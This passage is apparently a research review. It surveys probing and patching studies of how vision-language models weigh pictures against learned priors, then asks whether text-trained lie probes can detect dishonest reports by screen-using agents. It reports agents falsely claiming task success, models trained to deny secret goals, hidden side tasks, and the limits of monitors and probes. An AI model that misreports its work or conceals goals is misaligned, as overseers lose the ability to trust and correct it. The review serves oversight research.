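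They also trained linear probes for the visual attribute in the seven smaller models. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and at least 0.98 halfway through. In the early layers, the probes' confidence was about the same whether or not the model went on to follow the picture. In InternVL2-8B, for example, it averaged 0.958 when the model followed the picture and 0.961 when it didn't.

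This is reasonable evidence that a visible change of colour reaches the language backbone in both cases, but weaker evidence that the model represents the colour as blue, because the distance grows with any difference between the two pictures, including traces of editing. The researchers say that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test, which suggests that their probes may have learned something broader than the colour's name. If some answers counted as failures were correct but began with another word, the two groups would look more alike than they are.

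Across the seven smaller models, the final gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the success rate, compared with 0.198 for the distance between hidden states. But the first correlation is almost guaranteed, because a case counts as a success when "blue" ends with a higher score than "yellow", and the gap is the difference between those two scores. The second is hard to interpret because hidden states differ so much in scale between models. The average distance was 3.8 in LLaVA-Next and 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus.

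### Swapping the yellow banana into the hidden states

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tested which tokens the answer depends on. They ran a model on the original picture, stored its hidden states at a layer near the crossover, and inserted some or all of them into a run on the recoloured picture. For each of nine models, they counted how many of 100 answers flipped from the picture's colour to the usual one:

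| Hidden states replaced | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60% to 84% |
| Image tokens only | 51% to 84% |
| Text tokens only | 0% to 2% |
| Last token only | 0% to 1% |

The result in the top row follows almost automatically from the method. Every later layer computes its output from the hidden states below it, so if all of those states come from the run on the yellow banana, the model must give the same next word as it would for the yellow banana. The result would be about the same at any layer. The lack of flips from "yellow" to "blue" is also uninformative, because the researchers never inserted hidden states from a run on a blue banana.

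In most of the models, replacing the image tokens alone flipped nearly as many answers as replacing everything. So the layers after this depth must still get the colour from the image tokens, and they mostly overwrite any trace of "blue" or "yellow" that the last token may already hold.

This matters for truth probes because most of them read only the last token. In the middle layers, such a probe may miss visual evidence that later determines the answer, or detect an early tendency toward an answer that the model doesn't end up giving. The last token determines the answer only in later layers, where a probe may mainly be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

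Probing the image tokens instead would not solve the problem, because they usually come before the claim. A truth probe needs a later token, at a layer where the model has compared the claim with the picture.

Steering had only a small effect. The researchers averaged the difference between hidden states for recoloured and original pictures, and added this vector at every token in three models. They also adjusted 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy on the 293 items rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points at each model's best layer. In InternVL2-8B, which had the largest gain, 14 answers improved and three got worse. That gain appeared at layer 3, and steering near the crossover barely helped. The vector averages many different colour changes, so it doesn't specify which colour to report.

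### A correct count that fades before the answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, examined whether a model that gives the wrong count still represents the right one internally. They used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. Across 197 pairs of pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary ones but only six of the edited ones.

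Zhou and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe at every layer to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the last prompt token. They then examined the errors in which the model gave the familiar count instead of the correct one, using only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out data. In 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above one half. In later layers, the probes favored the familiar count.

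These figures may be somewhat high because each error could qualify at any of several layers. Even so, about half of the smaller model's errors and more than a third of the larger one's showed no strong trace of the correct count at the last token. In those cases, the model may have miscounted, or the evidence may have stayed in the image tokens, which the probes didn't read.

Zhou and colleagues also swapped the last token's hidden state between the two pictures in each pair and measured how far this moved the smaller model's scores towards the edited count. The swap did little until around layer 21 of 36. At layer 27, the average shift jumped from 0.07 to 0.22, and nearly all of that increase occurred in the attention step. This late effect fits with results from other models, where last-token swaps failed in the middle layers.

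At the last layer, where the swap reproduces the whole effect of changing the picture, the score shifted by only 0.30. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding or removing a leg multiplied the model's odds in favour of the correct count by about 1.35 (e^0.30).

### Is the picture or memory the default?

Models don't seem to consistently favour either the image or what they have learned. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma-3-12B pictures of strange scenes, each with an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the" beside a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, both models favoured "moon". With the pictures, the models favoured the usual word over the one matching the picture in only about a quarter of the examples.

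Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to find the 20 attention heads that most favoured the word the model had learned to expect (memory heads) and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture (picture heads). Both groups were concentrated in the late layers. Attention as a whole tended to favour the picture, while the feed-forward networks tended to favour memory. When they reduced the picture heads' attention to the image and increased the memory heads' attention to the text, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the expected word 74% of the time, up from 27%. The opposite change lowered the rate from 27% to 16%. Suppressing the picture heads' attention to the image didn't change accuracy on POPE, which asks ordinary questions about objects, so these heads seem to matter more when the picture conflicts with memory.

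In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the picture fixed and changed the question. They showed five models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked either what colour it was "here" or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. The models answered correctly 86% to 96% of the time when asked about the picture, but only 18% to 56% of the time when asked about the usual colour.

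To find the heads responsible, Lietzow and colleagues copied each head's output at the last token from one run into the other. They measured how far this moved the model's preference:

R = (M(patched) − M(target)) / (M(source) − M(target)), where M = score for "red" − score for "blue"

Suppose M is +2 when the question contains "usually" and −4 when it contains "here". If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers M to −1, then R is (−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2), or 0.5. The head accounts for half the difference in M between the two runs.

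Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had clearly positive or negative effects. Setting the main positive group to zero changed between 68% and 96% of answers to "usually" questions, but only between 0.8% and 7.5% of answers to "here" questions. Some of these heads redirect information, much like the router heads that select between an image and its caption, and a few late ones write the answer word directly. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision is the default and that memory has to override it.

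Their method may exaggerate this difference. The picture was the same in both runs, so the search found heads that respond to the change from "here" to "usually". Without those heads, a model may fail to respond to "usually" and answer as though the question were about the picture. When the researchers varied the picture and kept the question fixed, zeroing the heads they found changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. They acknowledge that a full test would vary both at once.

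What the model has to report also matters:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Name an object's colour | Picture's colour ahead in 58% to 96% of cases |
| Ortu and colleagues | Complete a sentence about a strange scene | Picture's word ahead in about three-quarters |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Say what colour an object usually is | Usual colour given in 18% to 56% |
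| Zhou and colleagues | Count parts of a familiar subject | Picture's count given in 3% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, found a similar split within the same six models. Before any further training, these models tended to answer from the picture for colour and size, and from memory for counts, weights and surroundings. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that edited pictures also lower accuracy by 47 percentage points on questions about direction and by 42 on questions about spatial relations. The difference between colours and counts may partly reflect how much visual evidence the model receives, since a recoloured banana fills many image patches with blue, while a third leg may occupy only a few.

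### A direction for following the picture

Li and colleagues tested whether models can switch between relying on a picture and relying on memory when asked. They told each model either to consider only the image or to ignore it, and counted an item as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions. The average score was 14.7% with pictures and 43.4% when a sentence stating the unusual fact replaced the picture.

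Nearly all of this gap appeared when models were told to use the evidence. They followed the picture 45.7% of the time and the sentence 73.9% of the time. When told to ignore the evidence, they did about equally well with both. Li and colleagues point out that the comparison favours text, because a model that reads "The horse has 5 legs" doesn't have to count the legs.

They then looked for a direction u that controls the choice. They fine-tuned each model to obey the two instructions, learned u from the fine-tuned version, and applied it to the original model with no instruction in the prompt:

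h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

The formula replaces the hidden state's component along u with a fixed amount c. One value of c makes the model follow the picture and another makes it follow memory. This intervention raised the average score from 14.7% to 37.7%, whereas using a random direction in place of u lowered it to 5.9%.

A steering test for truth has to rule out this effect. Suppose a researcher adds a candidate truth direction and the model changes its answer from "yellow" to "blue". The direction may represent truth, or it may overlap with u and make the model rely more on the picture. Asking what colour bananas usually are would help distinguish the two explanations, because relying more on the picture would make that answer worse.

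### Do the models really see well?

Li and colleagues offer vivid evidence that visual information survives to a VLM's final layer. They trained a separate network, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from that layer's hidden states for the image tokens. They then gave it the states for pictures of animals whose number of legs had been edited. All three VLMs tested almost always miscounted the legs, but human annotators saw the edited number in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. The drawing network had never trained on such animals, so it probably got the leg count from the hidden states.

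However, a model can preserve enough information to redraw a five-legged animal, as a photograph does, without having counted the legs. To count them, the model has to find the legs, tell them apart and arrive at "five", and the redrawn pictures don't show whether it did. The fine-tuning results suggest that counting is an obstacle, since training on questions about surroundings improved answers about colour a great deal but improved counting much less.

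*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested counting on a larger scale, with 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and an edited one, such as a rabbit with four ears. With reasoning turned off, sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of the edited pictures, so the changes were easy to see.

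The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on edited pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the models favour prior knowledge and haven't simply failed to count. But a model that sees the picture poorly would make the same errors. Suppose training gives a model odds of 100 to 1 for four legs over five. If the picture favours five by 50 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for four. If the model sees the legs so poorly that the picture favours five by only 3 to 1, the combined odds are about 33 to 1 for four, so the model answers "four" in both cases.

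Other results from the same study point both ways. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the answers, so the models must recognise the subject from the picture. In the two models examined, the parts to be counted received 35% and 20% more attention before correct answers than before incorrect ones. Yet the remedies helped only slightly:

| Change | Gain on edited pictures, in percentage points |
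|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 4.3 |
| Warn the model that pictures may be altered | 4.3 |
| Let the model reason before answering (four models) | 3.8 |
| Strengthen attention to the parts to count (14 models) | 3.3 |

The last figure uses the best of 12 settings for each model. If the correct count were usually already available in the model, we might expect larger gains from directing the model to it. Accuracy on edited pictures also fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, which suggests that counting was part of the difficulty. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) likewise found that extra views of the relevant evidence helped in some settings, but several models kept giving the usual answer.

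Perception clearly fails in some cases. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of failure in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. In a perceptual failure, a linear probe can't find the relevant information in the model's activations. In a cognitive failure, the probe can find it but the model still answers wrongly. They used a driving simulator to make street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian faced. They then trained probes at every stage of several small VLMs, from the vision encoder to the last layer.

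The presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrier could be read almost perfectly from the middle of the encoder onwards. The direction a pedestrian or bicycle faced often could not be read, or could be read only from how the image patches were arranged. All of these signals weakened quickly as the object moved further away.

A low probe score can't prove that information is missing. Theodoridis and colleagues averaged hidden states over many image tokens, which can hide fine detail, and a linear probe can't read information stored in a non-linear form. To address the second problem, they also probed the model's last step. After that step, the model applies only a linear map to choose the next word, so information that is not in linear form can no longer affect the choice.

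The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. Vo and colleagues, who separated unrecognised subjects from unknown facts, used their probes to choose a remedy for each question, such as repairing the image or supplying a missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, although some remedies give the model information it didn't have.

### "Latent truth" here means a colour

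Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call the visual difference that a model encodes before it answers "latent truth". This difference is a colour in their experiments, and the corresponding signal is a count in Zhou and colleagues' study. Neither is a truth direction, because a probe for "blue" scores a picture of a blue banana highly whatever anyone claims about it.

A test for a truth direction would have to vary the claim. With the blue banana in view, different probes should give these scores:

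| Claim | Truth | Match with the picture | Match with memory | Colour blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The banana in this picture is blue" | High | High | Low | High |
| "The banana in this picture is yellow" | Low | Low | High | High |
| "Bananas are usually yellow" | High | Low | High | High |
| "Bananas are usually blue" | Low | High | Low | High |

Only the truth column is based on different evidence for different claims, the picture for the first two and general knowledge for the last two. None of these studies applied a truth direction from text to such a set. The two questions in Lietzow and colleagues' experiment could easily be rewritten as these claims. Claims that a model misjudges would again need to be analysed separately, because many models report the colour in the picture even when asked about the usual colour.

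## What can probes tell an overseer about the honesty of agents that see?

Probes can give an overseer good evidence about whether an agent that works from text believes its own report. Nobody appears to have tested them for this purpose on agents that work from screenshots or camera images, and four searches of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no such study. The nearest studies probe text agents for false statements, or robot models for what they encode about a scene.

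### A false report about a saved file

Suppose an agent edits a document on a user's computer. It clicks "Save", receives a screenshot showing an error message, and reports "The file was saved." There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent misread the screen and took the message for a confirmation.
- It ignored the message and still expects that clicking "Save" worked.
- It represents the file as unsaved and says otherwise.

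Only the last is a knowing falsehood. The table shows what a perfect probe of each kind would find, with an honest report for comparison:

| Probe | Misread | Ignored | Knowingly false | Honest: "The save failed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: is the report right? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grounded truth: does the screen support "The file was saved"? | No | No | No | No |
| Knowing falsehood: does the agent represent its own report as false? | No | No | Yes | No |

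If an agent wrongly reports that it saved a file, a correctness probe or a grounded-truth probe can flag the error, but neither can distinguish a mistake from a lie. A knowing-falsehood probe can, but if it flags nothing, the file may still be unsaved because the agent could be mistaken.

Real probes would do worse, because they can only use what the hidden states contain. If the agent mistook the error message for a confirmation, its hidden states may look the same as after a real confirmation, in which case all three probes would miss the problem. If the agent ignored the message, the error may be readable in the visual tokens but not in the tokens of the agent's report. Finding the error in the visual tokens would not prove that the agent lied, since VLMs sometimes encode a picture correctly and still answer from memory.

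Agents often falsely report success. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex operated robots and claimed completion at the end of 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively. A separate judge, shown only the last camera frames that each agent had received, caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge of Codex's claims was the same underlying model in a fresh conversation, so that model could often recognise the failure from evidence that Codex already had. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that, across ten models acting in simulated environments, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

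These figures don't show how many of the claims were lies. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the failures of screen-operating agents into four types, including misreading the screen and assuming that a failed action succeeded. None of the four is a knowingly false report. In an example from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an item to an online shop, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the order. Its false claim was supported by the evidence it had seen. When a hidden check shows that a claim of completion is false, *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by text agents, sensibly counts the claim towards deception only if the agent had also seen evidence of the problem.

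### Knowing-falsehood probes on text agents

The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They count a response as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

- The conversation clearly states the fact, for example in the result of a tool call.
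- The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to lie.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a knowing falsehood. About three-quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". After a false answer, "No" is honest and "Yes" is a lie. After an honest answer, the reverse is true. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting whether the first answer was false.

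Four types of probe were trained on hidden states from six layers. The simplest averages the results of one linear probe per layer. The most complex is a small transformer with around 7 million parameters that compares tokens and layers. Monitoring an agent involves adding a follow-up question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and comparing the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

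Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on two sets of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes separated side-task steps from innocent ones with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their private reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, where the best probe of Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. They set these thresholds on the test data, so both detectors would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

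On most of the larger models, the linear probes scored within 0.05 of the complex ones. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the two most complex types reached 0.98. Linear probes may therefore miss part of the signal in some models.

A monitor that reads the transcript could in principle detect a hidden side task. To test lies that such a monitor could not detect, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. The same denial is a lie from one version and honest from another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Seven of these versions came from Cooney, whose own probes had done poorly on them, so better training data and larger probes can make a big difference. But a much simpler method, asking the model if it had been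 truthful and measuring how far it leaned towards "Yes" or "No", did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the most complex probe.

One version promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. It flagged only 2% of the same model's denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, a probe measures what the model represents in one conversation, and an overseer can't assume a result from one setting holds in another.

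All of these transcripts are text. None of the training data or tests that Hollinsworth and colleagues describe includes an image.

A probe with a high AUROC may also miss many lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by text agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. These rates are per turn, so false alarms accumulate over a long task. If they are independent, a 2% rate gives an honest agent a 64% chance of at least one in 50 turns (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

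### What agents represent about their surroundings

To call a report knowingly false, an overseer has to know what the agent represents about its situation. Several studies have tried to read this directly, but only those on robot models use images:

| Study | Agent | Input | What the researchers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b in a grid maze | Text | Position, key and door, from hidden states |
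| Wang and colleagues | Agents doing simulated household tasks | Text | Beliefs about objects, from yes-or-no answers |
| Lu and colleagues | The robot model OpenVLA | Camera images | Object relations and grasps, from hidden states |
| Jeong and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, a related model | Camera images | Object positions and effects of actions, from hidden states |

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the agent reasoned, probes read whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy. The result for the key is unsurprising, since the prompt states whether the agent has it. Probes read the agent's exact position with only 34.8% accuracy, but were within one step 95.5% of the time. After the agent reasoned, accuracy fell to about 89% for the key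 and the door, and to 13.1% for exact position.

They then measured how well the agent's moves fitted its beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

Both expected values use the beliefs that the probes read. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is at A and 20% that it is at B. Moving right is worth 1 at A and 0 at B, and moving up is the reverse. The best move is right, with an expected value of 0.8. Moving up has an expected value of 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 if the agent moves up.

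The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the agent's position had become harder to read. The earlier figure is shaky because the move values behind it, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from the agent's own choices, predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four. The researchers also found that replacing the agent's written reasoning redirected its moves far more than editing its hidden states did.

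In three of the failures examined, the agent walked into a wall after correctly reporting, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The agent deceived nobody in these cases, so a mismatch between what an agent represents and what it does is not enough to show dishonesty.

The second study, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), helps explain how an agent might ignore an error message. It examined 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning overlooked something it had just observed, such as a knife on a table. The researchers asked the agent yes-or-no questions at three points. To measure its belief, they compared its scores for "yes" and "no" and subtracted any leaning it showed when it had no information. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief. After acting, but before seeing the result, they had a strong and wrong one. Seeing the result moved this belief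 only slightly towards the truth.

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. They chose cases in which the agent had overlooked the observation, so the wrong beliefs are partly expected, but their timing is informative. An agent that has just clicked "Save" may already represent the file as saved when the error appears. If that belief persists, the agent is sincere when it reports that the file was saved, and a probe for knowing falsehoods should not flag the report.

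### Robot models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed one such model, OpenVLA. Its backbone is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from the same family in which Marks and Tegmark found truth directions. Linear probes detected facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the robot is holding the bowl" with over 90% accuracy at most layers.

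That figure is less impressive than it looks. Lu and colleagues kept any fact that was true in 1% to 99% of the training frames and didn't balance the data. For a fact that is true in 5% of frames, always answering "false" is 95% accurate. They also used only successful attempts at ten very similar tasks, so the results don't show whether the probes still work when something goes wrong.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict what a short series of movements would do to two mugs. The probe, which is linear in the hidden state for any given series, explained 90% to 98% of the variation in how far the mugs moved. Steering the robot model along the probe's direction had at most three-quarters of the effect of steering along the best available direction, and less than a fifth for some quantities. Steering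 worked much better when they also accounted for how the model turns hidden states into movements.

Other probes predict whether a robot will succeed. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that linear probes did this with 96.4% accuracy in the robot model GR00T. In another model, π0.5, failures clustered in particular starting layouts, so such probes may partly be recognising layouts where robots tend to fail.

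These results don't measure honesty because, as Lu and colleagues note, the models output no language and so make no statements that could be true or false. The results do show that linear probes can recover facts about a changing visual scene from a backbone that began as a text model. A grounded-truth probe would need those facts and the claim to compare them with.

### Deception or a visual mistake?

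*Debate with Images* (Fang, Hou and colleagues) distinguishes multimodal deception from hallucination by what the model recognises. For example, a user might show a model a picture of a deer and hope to hear that it is a rare horse. The model is hallucinating if it mistakes the deer for a horse, but deceiving if it recognises the deer and still says it is a rare horse. The paper's benchmark has 1,013 cases in six categories, including sycophancy, deliberate omission and fabrication. In one case, a user asks for text promoting a beach, and the model praises the beach without mentioning visible pollution.

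Annotators revised each case in the benchmark until the intended behaviour reliably appeared, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models deceive. Its results show that deception is hard to judge from outside the model. Independent human raters agreed with the original labels on 85% of cases. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 79% of cases and GPT-4o on 61%. The published error rates imply that about 71% of the responses were labelled deceptive, so a judge that always answered "deceptive" would have scored higher than GPT-4o. Having models debate each case while pointing to parts of the image raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about a quarter.

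Definitions also differ in what they require of the model. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, so a signal is deceptive if it leads someone to a belief that conflicts with the system's own and to an action that benefits the system, even if the signal isn't a statement. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had VLM agents play a three-dimensional game in which some players must mislead the others, and found that movement and other non-verbal behaviour contributed more to winning than talk did. A probe for false statements covers only part of what these researchers call deception.

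*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026), the closest experiment to the screenshot case, measures reading and reporting separately. It gave small VLMs the position of a red circle above a numbered line, as an image, as text or as both, and asked them to report it to a client who couldn't see the circle. The prompt offered a simulated payment that was highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle.

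Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 120 positions correctly when asked neutrally. When it was rewarded for giving a particular wrong number, it gave that number every time with text. With the image, it gave the rewarded number 87 times, the true number 20 times and some other wrong number 13 times. When the position was added as text to the image, it gave the rewarded number all 120 times again. Gemma 3 4B read only 75 of the 120 positions correctly, so many of its false reports may have been ordinary misreadings.

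Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent, and a model that follows a stated payoff may just be following instructions. But the experiment shows that the same model can misreport a fact at different rates depending on whether the fact is given as text or as an image. An overseer who measured misreporting only on text would have the wrong rate for images, even with a perfect detector.

### Should overseers use text-trained probes on these agents?

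One argument for using probes on agents that see is that the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues already generalise widely. They trained the probes mostly on artificial conversations written by other models, and the probes still worked on long agent tasks, secret goals and politically motivated falsehoods. Researchers can also run such probes on a VLM. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applied lie probes to Qwen3 VL 8B, although to detect false statements on censored topics, not about images. However, these tests all stayed within text, and even there probes have failed on sycophantic lies.

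Supporters can also point to where the probes read. They use only the last question and answer, which are text even if a screenshot came earlier, and Nikankin and colleagues found that image and text processing overlap most at the end of the prompt. Comparing the replies "Yes" and "No" might also cancel a modality offset, since both replies follow the same screenshot. For the linear probes, however, the cancellation is incomplete. Hollinsworth and colleagues convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting:

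contrast = σ(score for the dishonest reply) − σ(score for the honest reply)

Suppose these scores are +2 and −2 on text, which gives a contrast of 0.76. If a screenshot raises both by 4, to 6 and 2, the contrast falls to 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 set on text would then miss the lie. Subtracting the raw scores instead would give 4 in both cases, but this works only for linear probes and only if the offset is the same for both replies.

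The main objection is that most of the probes' training labels assume that a model believes what its context clearly states. That is reasonable for a tool result that reads "save failed", but an agent may receive a screenshot of the same message without taking it in. Labelling every report that contradicts a screenshot as a lie would therefore train probes on honest mistakes as well as knowing falsehoods. Overseers could instead ask the agent in a separate conversation, without any pressure, what the screen shows. But as Hasani Balyani points out, a correct answer shows only that the model can read the screen, not that it did so when it wrote the report.

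A second worry is that a probe may detect an instruction to deceive rather than a lie. Jayabahu found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions still separated the two when the model's response made no claim that could be false. The agents with hidden side tasks had such instructions, but an agent that wrongly reports that it saved a file usually has none. The tests with secret goals largely address this worry, because the same denial was honest or false depending on the model's training.

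*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that a probe can work reliably only if something consistent happens inside a model whenever it deceives. Human interrogators can use stress as a clue, but people can lie without stress. Lies about images may or may not produce the signal found in text. More varied training data would probably help, since the text probes were still improving when Hollinsworth and colleagues ran out of data. Visual examples would be an obvious addition.

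On balance, a text-trained probe is worth running on a visual agent as an extra source of warnings. But until someone has tested the probe on visual evidence, the absence of a warning should not reassure an overseer.

### Checks with screenshots

A useful validation set would vary the screen and the report separately. Assuming that the agent reads the screen correctly, different probes should give these scores:

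| What the probe reads | Error shown, "saved" | Error shown, "save failed" | Success shown, "saved" | Blank screen, "saved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | High | Low | Low | Low |
| An error on the screen | High | High | Low | Low |
| The word "saved" | High | Low | High | High |

The test needs cases where the agent honestly reports an error, because without them a probe that only recognises error messages would look like a lie detector. The blank screen shows whether the probe's score depends on the image at all. Showing the same agent each message as text would reveal how much of any loss in the probe's performance comes from using images.

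Overseers should also label the file's true status from the computer's records, not from another model's judgment of the screenshot. The judge in *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025), which decides from screenshots whether a task is complete, was right at most 73% of the time. If labels in a balanced test are wrong at random 27% of the time, even a perfect probe will appear to have an AUROC of only 0.73. To separate lies from misreadings, overseers should also record what the agent says about the screen, both in a separate conversation and in the same run. Asking in the same run can change the report, though. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote down the circle's position before reporting it, the difference between image and text nearly disappeared.

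An overseer needs to set separate thresholds for text and images, because the modality offset can shift every score. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of honest reports based on screenshots cause false alarms, the overseer needs to test about 300 such reports and get no alarms (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Even a carefully set threshold can fail on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a non-linear probe to predict when a robot is about to fail, and chose thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which they could certify a threshold. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of such runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for other methods. An overseer should therefore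 check the threshold again whenever the agent starts using unfamiliar software.

Checking the outcome directly is often better than probing. The overseer in the screenshot case can look for the file. For text agents, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and that most of the resulting reports were misleading. An overseer can identify the unread files from a log of the files the agent opened. Probes are more useful when no such record exists, such as when an agent describes a camera feed that nobody else is watching.

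### From small open models to deployed agents

Researchers have mostly probed open VLMs with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters, while the agents people rely on are much larger and usually closed. Results can change even between neighbouring sizes. In Hasani Balyani's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the paid-for answer 33 fewer times with images than with text, but the 7-billion-parameter version gave it only five fewer times. Larger size seems to help probes on text, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. Whether the same holds for visual evidence is unknown.

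Outsiders also can't read the hidden states of closed models. *AgentDecept* worked around this by feeding transcripts from Gemini agents into an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model. This can detect signs of deception in a transcript, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the report. The developer would have to run a probe on Gemini itself or give an independent overseer access to Gemini's hidden states to find that out.
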